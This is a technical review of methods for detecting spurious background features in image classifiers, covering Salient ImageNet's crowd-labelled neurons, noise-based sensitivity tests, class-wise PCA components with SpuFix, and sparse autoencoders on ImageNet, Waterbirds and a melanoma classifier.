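Zhang and colleagues rely on people to say which relations are wrong. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to avoid this in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They study vision transformers using a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates part of the model's computation. At each layer, the transcoder represents the image with a small number of active features, ideally one per recognisable concept, and uses them to reconstruct what the model computes in that layer and later ones. The transcoder's weights don't depend on the image, and they show how strongly each feature feeds into another. The researchers call the resulting network of features a concept circuit.

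For each class, they find the feature with the most influence on the logit. They then compare how strongly every other feature feeds into it with how often the two are active together on images of that class:

| | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong weight** | Causal | Spurious |
| **Weak weight** | Non-discriminative | (no name) |

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, this picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", the same spurious features that earlier researchers had found with human help. The reported results cover only these two classes, and a person still has to look at a feature's images to see what it represents.

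The rule works for feeders because most hummingbird photographs don't show one. But if nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass, a grass feature will be active in nearly all of them, and a model that relies on it will also give it a strong weight. Grass would then count as causal under the rule. Chen and colleagues combined images from three collections to reduce this problem, but that doesn't help if the cows stand on grass in all three. Zhang and colleagues' method has an advantage because a person can say that grass and cows are different things, however often they appear together.

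The rule can also produce false positives. Chen and colleagues note that two features that are rarely active together can have a strong weight between them because of interference, without any real interaction. The rule uses this same pattern to mark features as spurious. To check their circuits, they multiplied each weight by how often the two features were active together, then neutralised the ten highest-ranked features for each of 50 classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, but only to 48% when they ranked features by weight alone. The check therefore supports the circuits in general more than it supports using strong weights between features that are rarely active together to identify spurious ones.

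They had more success when they knew the backgrounds in advance. Using Waterbirds, they extracted one circuit from images with water and another from images with land, then neutralised the features that appeared in only one of the two. A CLIP-based classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while its accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Neutralising randomly chosen active features instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%, so the circuits evidently contained features that encoded the background. They don't report accuracy on landbirds on water, which would show whether the classifier had just become more likely to answer "waterbird".

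A transcoder may also misrepresent how the model it imitates works. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that transcoders can replace part of a vision transformer and preserve its performance on new tasks. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which a transcoder reproduced the right behaviour while replacing a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step shortcuts. So even when a transcoder matches the model's answers, a feature such as "bird feeder" may not affect the class by the route the circuit indicates.

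## Can people label individual neurons as object or background?

People can usually tell whether a highlighted patch of a photograph belongs to a duck or to the water around it. Singla and Feizi showed paid workers on Mechanical Turk the patches a neuron responds to and asked whether they were part of the object. They used the answers to mark object and context in thousands of photographs, a collection they named Salient ImageNet.

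### From a neuron to five votes

The neurons come from the penultimate layer of an adversarially robust ResNet-50. Neurons in such networks more often match something a person can recognise, and changing an image to raise their activation produces visible changes instead of meaningless noise. The labelling has four steps:

1. Score every neuron's importance to a class with the measure described earlier, mean activation times class weight. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons of the 2,048.
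2. For each of these, find the five images assigned to the class that activate the neuron most. Make a heatmap for each image by enlarging the neuron's activation map, and an amplified version by changing the pixels to raise the activation.
3. Show all this to five workers, along with the class's name, its definition and some typical photographs. Ask whether the neuron responds to the main object, a separate object or the background.
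4. Label the neuron spurious for that class if at least three workers choose a separate object or the background, and core if at least three choose the main object.

The amplified images are meant to help when a heatmap covers several things. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but only the wires grew stronger in the amplified image. However, when the workers gave their required explanations, they mentioned the highlighted regions more than 1,200 times and the amplified ones only 29 times, so the labels are based mainly on the heatmaps.

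The wording of the question also affected workers' answers. In a trial run, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the image's label. Workers called limbs spurious for "dog", because you can still recognise a dog without seeing its legs. The final version asked whether the feature was part of the object.

### Why not start from the network's mistakes?

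Looking for neurons that are active when the network makes mistakes seems more direct. Barlow, an earlier method by Singla and other researchers, ranked neurons by the mutual information between their activation and the network's failures. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose every drake in the training set is on water, and the network recognises all of them by the water. It makes no mistakes, so the water neuron's mutual information with failure is zero, and the method would miss the neuron the network relies on most. Ranking neurons by their contribution to the class score would find it, because it is active in every image and has a large weight.

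### One neuron in eight

The first study covered 232 classes, and workers labelled 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs (13.8%) spurious, affecting 93 classes. Singla and colleagues found a similar rate (12.2%) when they extended the study to the other 768 ImageNet classes, even though the first study had used only classes on which two networks did especially well or especially badly.

| | First study | All of ImageNet |
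|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Class-neuron pairs | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious neuron | 93 | 357 |
| Classes where all five neurons were spurious | 3 | 15 |

In the first study, only the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt" had no core neuron. Each is usually a small part of a larger scene, such as a keyboard or a person.

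A label based on five images is useful only if the neuron responds to the same thing in other images. To check this, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of each class that activated a spurious neuron most, and showed workers the top five and bottom five of those 65. For 152 of the 160 neurons (95%), most workers said that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets.

The larger study used a harder test, with 15 heatmaps from the top 260 images. The neurons passed in 96.5% of core pairs but 86.8% of spurious ones. So in about one in eight spurious pairs, the neuron did not have a clear, consistent focus across those images. The test checks only that the heatmaps are consistent, so a neuron that workers had wrongly labelled spurious could still pass.

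Some votes were close. For one Alpine ibex neuron, which seems to respond to mountains, three workers chose the background or a separate object and two chose the ibex. One of those two mentioned the ibex's leg and head.

Occasional errors matter more for the spurious labels because core neurons are much more common. Suppose, for illustration, that each worker independently answers correctly 80% of the time, so a majority of five is right 94% of the time. If 400 of the 5,000 pairs were spurious, majority voting would correctly label about 377 of them but also mislabel about 266 of the 4,600 core pairs as spurious. About four in ten spurious labels would then be wrong. The real workers may have been much more accurate, but it makes sense to check a spurious label before acting on it.

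### The drake and the water

The labels describe the robust network. To find out whether other networks use the same features, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much accuracy fell. They avoided blacking the regions out, because ordinary networks haven't trained on images with black patches and might fail for that reason alone. The noisy image is

$$x^* = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

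where $x$ is the original image, $z$ is a random value for each pixel drawn from a standard normal distribution, $m$ is the heatmap scaled from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel's noise is multiplied by the heatmap's value there. Most tests used $\sigma = 0.25$, which leaves the content of the picture recognisable to a person.

Core accuracy is the network's accuracy when noise is added to the spurious regions, leaving only the core regions intact. Spurious accuracy is its accuracy when noise is added to the core regions instead. A network that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

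An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the training images in the class "drake". Adding noise to the region highlighted by either of the two spurious neurons, such as the water, reduced accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to the region highlighted by any of the three core neurons, such as the bird's head, reduced accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

However, the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the spurious heatmaps covered more of the image or were brighter, and so let in more noise. Singla and Feizi therefore increased $\sigma$ for the core regions until the total amount of noise was about the same. They did this where needed for 15 classes and reported similar trends, but the individual results are more mixed:

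| Class | Noise on a spurious region | Noise on a core region, same $\sigma$ | Noise on a core region, similar total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 46.2 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Ostrich | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Ringlet (a butterfly) | 36.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| Jacamar (a bird) | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |

The numbers are losses in percentage points. After the correction, the gap for drakes shrinks but remains large. It reverses for jacamars, house finches and two of the other ten classes, so the original test was misleading for four of the 15 classes. Each figure comes from only 65 images, so one image changes it by about 1.5 points.

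### Why the averages misled

In the first study, the two kinds of noise harmed each of the four ordinary networks about equally when averaged over classes. Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks did not differentiate between core and spurious regions, but their follow-up study gives good reasons to doubt this.

First, the two averages came from different images, because core accuracy counted only images with a spurious heatmap, which excluded any class without a spurious neuron. Second, the spurious heatmaps were less reliable. Third, the heatmaps have soft edges and often overlap, so noise meant for the water could also fall on the duck.

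Singla and colleagues changed the test to deal with these problems. They used the same images for both measurements and merged each image's core heatmaps into one mask. They widened the mask by 30 pixels in every direction because the merged heatmaps often missed parts of the object. Everything outside the mask counted as surroundings. In the revised test, ResNet-50 lost 7.8 points from noise on the surroundings and 34.6 from noise on the object. All 42 networks in the new study lost more from noise on the object.

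So the earlier average doesn't show that networks treat object and background alike. But the new average has its own bias. Any water within thirty pixels of the duck now counts as part of the duck, which is a wide margin in an image 224 pixels across, so noise on the "object" also removes some of the context. An average can also hide classes like the drake. Even classes with the same ordinary accuracy can differ greatly. One network classified every triumphal arch and every ostrich correctly without noise, but with very strong noise on the spurious regions it recognised about 40% of the arches and almost none of the ostriches.

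### Comparing 42 networks

Some networks tolerate noise better than others, wherever it falls. To correct for this, Singla and colleagues divided the difference between core accuracy $a_C$ and spurious accuracy $a_S$ by the largest difference possible for a network with the same average:

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}$$

They call this relative core sensitivity (RCS). ResNet-50's accuracies are 0.845 and 0.576, so the difference is 0.269 and the average is 0.710. The largest possible difference is $2 \times 0.290 = 0.580$, so the RCS is $0.269 / 0.580 = 0.46$. A higher value suggests more reliance on the object.

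| Network | No noise | Noise on surroundings | Noise on object | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 |
| EfficientNet-B4 (CNN) | 87.2% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 0.33 |
| Inception-V4 (CNN) | 87.6% | 81.9% | 67.7% | 0.28 |
| DeiT-B/16 (transformer) | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| ViT-T/16 (small transformer) | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 0.52 |
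| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 |

EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 are almost equally accurate without noise, but their core accuracies differ by nine points. Standard accuracy therefore misses something that this test detects. (Noise on the surroundings even made EfficientNet-B4 more accurate.)

The average RCS was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, and CLIP's transformers had the lowest values. The researchers concluded that transformers rely more on spurious features and suggested this might be because they have less built-in structure suited to images.

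That conclusion looks weak. DeiT-B/16 lost only 4.1 points when the noise was on the object, so the noise evidently removed little of the information it needed, and the test can't show much about where that information comes from. Dividing by the largest possible difference doesn't solve this. *Spuriosity Rankings*, a later paper that shares three authors with this one, lists the problem among the noise test's shortcomings. Newer networks, especially transformers, often train on noisy images, so the drops in their scores aren't comparable with those of other networks. Among networks trained without labels, Singla and colleagues found similar values for transformers and ResNets.

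Another problem for the comparison with CLIP is that the images all come from ImageNet's training set, which most of the networks had trained on but CLIP had not.

### Training with the heatmaps

The larger dataset has over a million heatmaps, enough to train with. Singla and colleagues proposed core risk minimisation (CoRM), which trains a network to give the right answer even when everything outside the object is noisy:

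$$\min_\theta\; E_{(x,c,y)}\, E_z\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1-c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the core mask, $y$ is the correct label, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. Pixels stay as they are where $c$ is 1. If no mask is available, one can set $c$ to 1 everywhere, which gives standard training.

They added noise only to randomly chosen batches of images, because networks trained with noise in every batch became less accurate on clean images. They also penalised the network when small changes outside the object had a large effect on the loss.

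| Training method for ResNet-50 | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise outside the object | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Penalty outside the object | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

Using both raised core accuracy by about 12 points without reducing ordinary accuracy. This gain could reflect a general tolerance for noise, because the test adds the same kind of noise as the training, in roughly the same places. But general tolerance would probably have raised spurious accuracy too. Spurious accuracy fell by about three points, which suggests that the network did come to rely more on the object. The reported tests don't include objects in unusual real settings, so it's unclear whether CoRM would help with a cow on a beach.

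### A robust network as a stand-in

Using one robust network to find features for all the others assumes that they all learn similar things. But in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) show with theory and experiments that adversarial training can increase reliance on the background.

A simplified version of their argument uses two cues, one from the object and one from the background, that carry the same signal. A linear model can give them weights of (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5) and make the same predictions. Now let an attacker change the input by a total distance of at most $\varepsilon$, measured as ordinary straight-line distance, which mathematicians call the $\ell_2$ norm. The attacker can change the score by at most

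$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w_o^2 + w_b^2}$$

The largest change in the output is $\varepsilon$ for the first pair of weights and $0.71\varepsilon$ for the second. Using the background makes the model harder to attack, so adversarial training favours using it. If the attacker can instead change every input by up to $\varepsilon$ (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the largest change in the output is $\varepsilon(|w_o| + |w_b|)$, which is the same for both pairs. The background then has an advantage only if its values are on a larger scale than the object's, because a smaller weight is enough.

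The experiments broadly agree. Of ten ResNets trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, nine had a larger background gap on ImageNet-9 than ordinary ResNets, and all ten lost more accuracy on Waterbirds when the background didn't match the bird. Of ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, five had a larger background gap and six lost more accuracy on Waterbirds. Singla and Feizi's robust network was trained against $\ell_2$ attacks.

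It may therefore give some spurious features more weight than an ordinary network would. *Spuriosity Rankings* argues that this is acceptable when the aim is to find spurious features, since the network is more likely to overlook core ones. That seems reasonable for making a list of suspects, but each suspect still needs testing in the network that someone plans to use. Singla and colleagues' noise tests on individual features show how much the results can vary:

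| Class with a spurious background feature | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead turtle | 73.8 | 35.4 | 30.8 | 53.8 |
| Three-toed sloth | 64.6 | 24.6 | 4.6 | 67.7 |
| Dung beetle | 50.8 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 52.3 |
| Police van | 44.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 3.1 |

The losses are again in percentage points. CLIP's accuracy on the sloth fell to zero. CLIP lost slightly more than ResNet-50 on sloths and dung beetles but far less on police vans, so general tolerance of noise can't explain the whole pattern. A feature that matters a great deal to one network may hardly matter to another.

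### What the labels miss

Inspecting five neurons per class leaves most of the layer unexamined. In the first study, each of the five ranks had at least 19 spurious neurons, and the fourth and fifth had the most. There's no reason to think the sixth would have none, and Singla and Feizi say that a thorough analysis may need more than five. A class without a spurious label may therefore still have spurious features. Neuhaus and colleagues also point out that a feature labeled spurious isn't necessarily harmful.

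Singla and Feizi warn that their heatmap-based method may not work for features such as gender or race, which don't occupy a separate region of the image. If a hair-colour classifier uses a person's gender, for example, the heatmap may just highlight the face.

*Spuriosity Rankings* partly avoids this problem by also using the images that activate a neuron least. In a network trained to distinguish blond from brown hair in CelebA, it found neurons that responded to faces instead of hair. For such a neuron, the people in the most activating images appeared to be of one race, and those in the least activating images appeared to be of another. The heatmap showed that the neuron responded to the face, and the difference between the two sets of images suggested that it was responding to race.

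The same paper reports a test of the method on Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is known in advance. The robust network's features were kept fixed and only a new final layer was trained, which takes minutes. Some of the important neurons responded only to the background, and the bottom images for each kind of bird showed the opposite background. This is evidence that the method can find a real shortcut, though a deliberately planted one is probably easier to find than most.

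### Replacing noise with real photographs

*Spuriosity Rankings* also replaces the noise test. Besides the problem of comparing networks, it objects that noisy images are unnatural and that the results depend too much on the strength of the noise. Its alternative is to sort real photographs by how strongly they activate a class's spurious neurons. For a class with a set $S$ of spurious neurons, an image's spuriosity is

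$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \frac{r_j(x) - \mu_j}{s_j}$$

where $r_j(x)$ is neuron $j$'s activation on the image, and $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activation over the class. An otter in rippling water scores high, and an otter on land scores low. The spurious gap is a network's accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation images of each class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest.

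All 89 networks did 10 to 30 points worse on the low-scoring images. This supports the labels, because features that workers identified in one network predict where many others fail. The results also reverse the finding about CLIP. After accounting for accuracy on the high-scoring images, CLIP models without ImageNet training did best on the low-scoring ones, and adversarially robust networks did worst. CLIP may have an advantage because the spurious neurons come from a network trained on ImageNet, while CLIP learned from other images. Much of its lead disappeared when the researchers trained a new final layer for it on ImageNet.

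Using real photographs avoids artificial noise, but the images can differ in more than the spurious feature. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that ImageNet's background cues tend to be stronger when the object is small or away from the centre. If high-scoring images therefore contain smaller objects, which are usually harder to recognise, the spurious gap may understate how much the context helps.

In 15.7% of the classes, networks did better without the spurious feature. The largest difference was for "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on images that scored high for the spurious feature. These images tend to show the rest of the car, and ImageNet has several classes for cars. Nearly two-thirds of the spurious features were core for some other class, so this kind of confusion isn't surprising. In the five classes where accuracy fell most on high-scoring images, 80% of those images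 contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-scoring ones, so some of the "errors" are reasonable descriptions of the photograph.

### Doing without the workers

*Spuriosity Rankings* reports that a person needs only 30 to 40 seconds to judge a class, but it also suggests a way to automate the job. A segmentation model could outline the object, and software could flag any neuron whose heatmap lies mostly outside the outline. This is close to the location check described earlier. It would miss graffiti on a freight car, which a worker would catch, because the graffiti falls inside the outline.

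Another approach does not need access to a model's neurons. *SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4 to propose 32 possible spurious features for each of 100 ImageNet classes, then measured how much each feature affected the accuracy of several older multimodal models. For "tench", the largest accuracy gap was 18.0 points for LLaVA 1.6, with a fishing rod as the cue, and 5.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, with reeds. The method can find only features that GPT-4 proposes, and choosing the largest of 32 gaps will make some differences look important by chance.

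## Do combinations of neurons reveal background features that single neurons miss?

Singla and Feizi's workers judged neurons one at a time, which works best if each feature has its own neuron. But ResNet-50 has only 2,048 penultimate-layer neurons for 1,000 classes, about two per class. A hummingbird has a beak, wings and a bright throat, so classes must share neurons, and most neurons probably respond to more than one thing. A class's logit is a weighted sum of neuron activations, so thirty neurons that each respond slightly to feeders can raise it as much as one that responds strongly. Someone inspecting those thirty neurons individually might mistake each one for an unimportant bird neuron.

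Neuhaus and colleagues look for groups of neurons whose contributions to a class vary together. They apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to one class at a time.

### Splitting a class score into components

They first multiply each neuron's activation by its weight for class $k$:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$$

The entries of $\psi_k(x)$ add up to the class's logit, apart from the constant $b_k$. Next, they average $\psi_k$ over the training images of the class to get $\bar\psi_k$, and compute the covariance matrix

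$$C = \sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\psi_k(x_s) - \bar\psi_k\big)\big(\psi_k(x_s) - \bar\psi_k\big)^\top$$

where $I_k$ is the set of those images. The eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $C$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The weighted activations vary most along $v_1$, then along $v_2$, and so on. Component $l$ contributes

$$\alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\; v_l^\top \big(\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k\big)$$

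to the logit, where $v_{lj}$ is the $j$-th entry of $v_l$. The second factor measures how far the image is from the class average along $v_l$. The first factor is the sum of the entries of $v_l$, which is how much one step in that direction changes the logit. Adding everything up gives the logit exactly:

$$f_k(x) = \bar f_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $\bar f_k$ is the class's average logit over its training images.

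In an invented example, a hummingbird class has two neurons. The first responds to folded wings and feeders, and the second to spread wings and feeders. Their class weights are 1 and 0.5, $b_k$ is zero, and the four kinds of photograph are equally common.

| Photograph | Activations | Weighted activations | Component 1 | Component 2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perched, no feeder | 3, 2 | 3, 1 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
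| Flying, no feeder | 1, 6 | 1, 3 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Perched, feeder | 7, 10 | 7, 5 | +4 | 0 | 12 |
| Flying, feeder | 5, 14 | 5, 7 | +4 | 0 | 12 |

The average of the weighted activations is (4, 4), and the covariance matrix has 20 on the diagonal and 12 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The third photograph differs from the average by (3, 1), so component 1 contributes $\sqrt2 \times 4/\sqrt2 = 4$. Component 2 contributes 0 and the average contributes 8, so the logit is $4 + 0 + 8 = 12$.

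Each neuron responds to both wings and feeders, but component 1 depends only on the feeder. Component 2 separates perched birds from flying ones but adds nothing to the logit, because the changes in the two neurons' weighted activations cancel out.

PCA also ranks features by how much their contributions vary, whereas Singla and Feizi's measure uses a neuron's average contribution. In the earlier example, a feeder neuron that contributed 3 in 15% of images had an average contribution of only 0.45. But its standard deviation was about 1.07, higher than that of a feather neuron contributing nearly the same amount to every image. PCA can't reveal a background feature that is always present. If every drake is on water, the water's contribution hardly varies, so it ends up in the average $\bar f_k$ instead of in a component.

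### Starting from a grey image

A component is a list of 2,048 numbers, so a person needs some way to see what it represents. Neuhaus and colleagues show the training images with the highest $\alpha_l$, along with an artificial image. They start from uniform grey and change the pixels over 200 steps to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible:

$$z_l^{(k)} = g + \underset{\|\delta\|_2 \le 30}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \alpha_l^{(k)}(g + \delta)$$

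Here $g$ is the grey image and $\delta$ is the change to it. The limit of 30 on the size of $\delta$ is meant to prevent exaggerated patterns. Like Singla and Feizi's amplified images, the method needs an adversarially robust network.

But Singla and Feizi started from photographs that already contained the feature. Starting from a grey image shows whether the feature emerges when it isn't already there. For one hummingbird component, a feeder appeared with no bird. If the network also confidently classifies such an image as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the prediction, which makes it a harmful spurious feature.

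For each class, the researchers made these images for the 128 components with the most variance, then kept the ten whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A machine learning researcher looked at each one's artificial image and five top training images, with heatmaps of the regions that contributed to the component. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the artificial image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs showed the same thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the object. (Graffiti on a freight car would fail the last condition if read strictly, so the labeller presumably counted it as separate from the car.)

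Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and rejected 15, which left 322 features in 233 classes.

### Hummingbirds, freight cars and fireboats

Salient ImageNet lists 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes, but this higher count doesn't establish that inspecting single neurons is more productive. Its criteria were looser, since workers only had to judge that a neuron responded to something other than the object. The two studies also used different robust networks, and Salient ImageNet examined five neurons per class while the other study examined ten components.

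For a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues computed the top five components in Singla and Feizi's network. For hummingbirds, the top five neurons fired most strongly on similar photographs, and none revealed the feeder. The components separated the training images into more varied groups, including photographs with feeders.

Inspecting single neurons had also missed graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala". Later tests on real photographs showed that Singla and Feizi's network did rely on all three features as shortcuts. Both methods found the water jet for "fireboat".

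A single neuron might still respond to feeders but rank below the top five by average contribution. The top five neurons can be repetitive. Three of the "badger" neurons had the same five top photographs. Four of the five "groom" neurons responded to much the same thing, yet the workers' votes labeled three of them spurious and one core. The components for "groom" separated out the bride, the ceiling lights, and trees or bushes.

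Different PCA components can also show the same feature. Two components for "lumbermill" showed tree trunks, and two for "English foxhound" showed a white fence. But the top photographs of different components included at most ten pairs of identical images in any class, compared with up to 28 for single neurons.

### Photographs with the feature but not the object

To test whether a feature can trigger a prediction by itself, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by $\alpha_l$. They checked the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class, and looked for ones that didn't show the object but that three ordinary classifiers also assigned to the class. They found 77 for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car".

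Many of the hummingbird images showed red flowers instead of feeders. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, so the researchers also searched Flickr for them. One of the koala images shows a grasshopper among leaves, and all four classifiers classified it as "koala" even though "grasshopper" is an ImageNet class.

They then built a larger test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, one feature per class. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature and not the object. A network's score for class $k$ is the AUC

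$$\text{AUC}_k = P\big(p_k(x) > p_k(s)\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$, $x$ is a random ImageNet test image of the class, and $s$ is a random image showing only the spurious feature. The overall score is the average over the 100 classes. A network that recognised the objects should get close to 1.

The robust ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.630 overall but only 0.279 for "flagpole". An AUC below 0.5 means the network usually gave a higher flagpole probability to a flag without a pole than to a real flagpole.

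A network can have a high AUC for a class and still give that label to many images that don't contain the object. If it gives every real quill a "quill" probability of 0.9 and every page of handwriting 0.8, its AUC is 1, though it labels all the handwriting "quill". ConvNeXt-L, a large CNN, behaved similarly. Its AUC for "quill" was 0.93, but it labelled more than 70% of the handwriting images "quill". For "puck", its AUC was 0.69 and it labelled every image "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that the puck is so small in the training photographs, or even missing from them, that the network learned only the players and the rink.

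### How the choice of images affects the scores

The researchers kept a photograph for Spurious ImageNet only if it fooled at least two of four classifiers (the robust ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B). The scores therefore don't measure how often an ordinary photograph of a feeder would fool a network. They are probably lower than scores on randomly chosen photographs would be.

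This choice also puts those four classifiers at a disadvantage. ConvNeXt-B scored 0.802, while ResNet-50, which wasn't used in the selection, scored 0.851 despite being less accurate on ImageNet (81.2% against 84.4%). Selection can't explain all the differences, though, because ResNet-101 wasn't used either and scored only 0.748. Small gaps between networks on this test don't mean much, but a score well below 1 is still evidence of a problem, because none of the photographs contains the object.

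### Removing a component from the score

Since each component's contribution is a separate term in the logit, one can subtract it. Neuhaus and colleagues' method, SpuFix, removes the positive contributions of the components labelled spurious, written $\mathcal{S}_k$:

$$f_k^{*}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \alpha_l^{+}(x)$$

Here $f_k^{*}$ is the corrected logit, and $\alpha_l^{+}$ equals the component's contribution when that is positive and zero otherwise.

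In the two-neuron example, SpuFix lowers the logit of the feeder photographs from 12 to 8 and leaves the others at 4. Half of the feeder's effect remains because $\alpha_l$ is measured from the class average and half of the photographs contain a feeder. SpuFix would remove 85% of the effect if 15% of the photographs contained a feeder, but only 5% if 95% did. It therefore works best on features that appear in a minority of the class's images.

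To use SpuFix on another network, one needs a matching direction in that network's weighted activations $\tilde\psi_k$. The researchers choose the direction whose values vary most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training images of the class:

$$b_l^{(k)} \propto \sum_{s \in I_k} \big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\, \alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)$$

This requires no retraining or new labels. The matching directions may overlap, so the method corrects for that before subtracting anything.

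| Network | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4%, 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | ImageNet | 84.8%, 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet | 81.1%, 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 (transformer) | ImageNet | 87.1%, 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0%, 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
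| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0%, 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| CLIP ViT-L | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 88.2%, 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

The robust network's score rose by 0.133, while its accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The score improved for 95 of the 100 classes, and for "bookshop" it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Losing some of that accuracy may be desirable, because in classes such as "balance beam", cropping often removes the object from the test image, so the network could only have been right by using the surroundings.

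Stronger networks gained much less. They had less room to improve, and the components came from a different network, so the matching directions may capture only part of what these networks use.

The robust network's large gain needs a separate check because the same quantity, $\alpha_l$, determined both which photographs entered the test set and what SpuFix removed. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected ten photographs for each of three classes without using $\alpha_l$ or any network's predictions. On these photographs, SpuFix reduced wrong "hummingbird" predictions from six to three, "gondola" from eight to four, and "flagpole" from seven to zero. Thirty photographs aren't many, but the improvement evidently doesn't depend entirely on how the researchers built the original test set.

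### Larger training sets

ImageNet-21k is a much larger version of ImageNet with separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Training on it encourages a network to distinguish a flag from a flagpole. ViT-B scored 0.850 when trained on ordinary ImageNet and 0.931 when trained on ImageNet-21k. Further training on the 1,000 ordinary classes lowered the latter score to 0.917. Most of the other networks declined similarly, but two Swin transformers improved, one from 0.808 to 0.877.

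Pretraining on more images didn't help as reliably as pretraining on more classes. A ConvNeXt-L scored 0.879 when pretrained on billions of captioned web images, compared with 0.910 when pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Even networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet could score as low as 0.5 on classes such as "flagpole" and "bakery". All these networks date from 2023 or earlier.

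### Sparse autoencoders

PCA can't find more components than there are neurons, and its components have to be perpendicular, though real features needn't be. Graffiti and rail tracks, for example, may have overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder avoids both limits. It is a small network that learns a long list of directions $v_j$, called a dictionary, and approximates each image's activations $z$ with just a few of them:

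$$z \approx b + \sum_j c_j v_j, \qquad \text{with most } c_j = 0$$

Training minimises the error of this approximation while keeping the number or size of the non-zero $c_j$ small. The same dictionary serves every class.

*From What to How* trained an autoencoder with 30,000 directions on CLIP, using up to 64 of them per image. An automatic labeller gave the directions 5,363 different names, compared with fewer than 500 for ordinary PCA. Part of this difference arises because PCA can produce only as many components as the layer has dimensions. The comparison also didn't include class-wise PCA. Most of the autoencoder's directions were hard to interpret, though those with stronger activations tended to be clearer.

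The same study used the directions to look for shortcuts in a melanoma classifier. Two of the most influential directions responded to a red or pink tint in the background. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on harmless lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had evidently learned to treat redness as a sign of a harmless lesion. Checking where a unit fires might well miss a tint, because a tint can cover the whole photograph.

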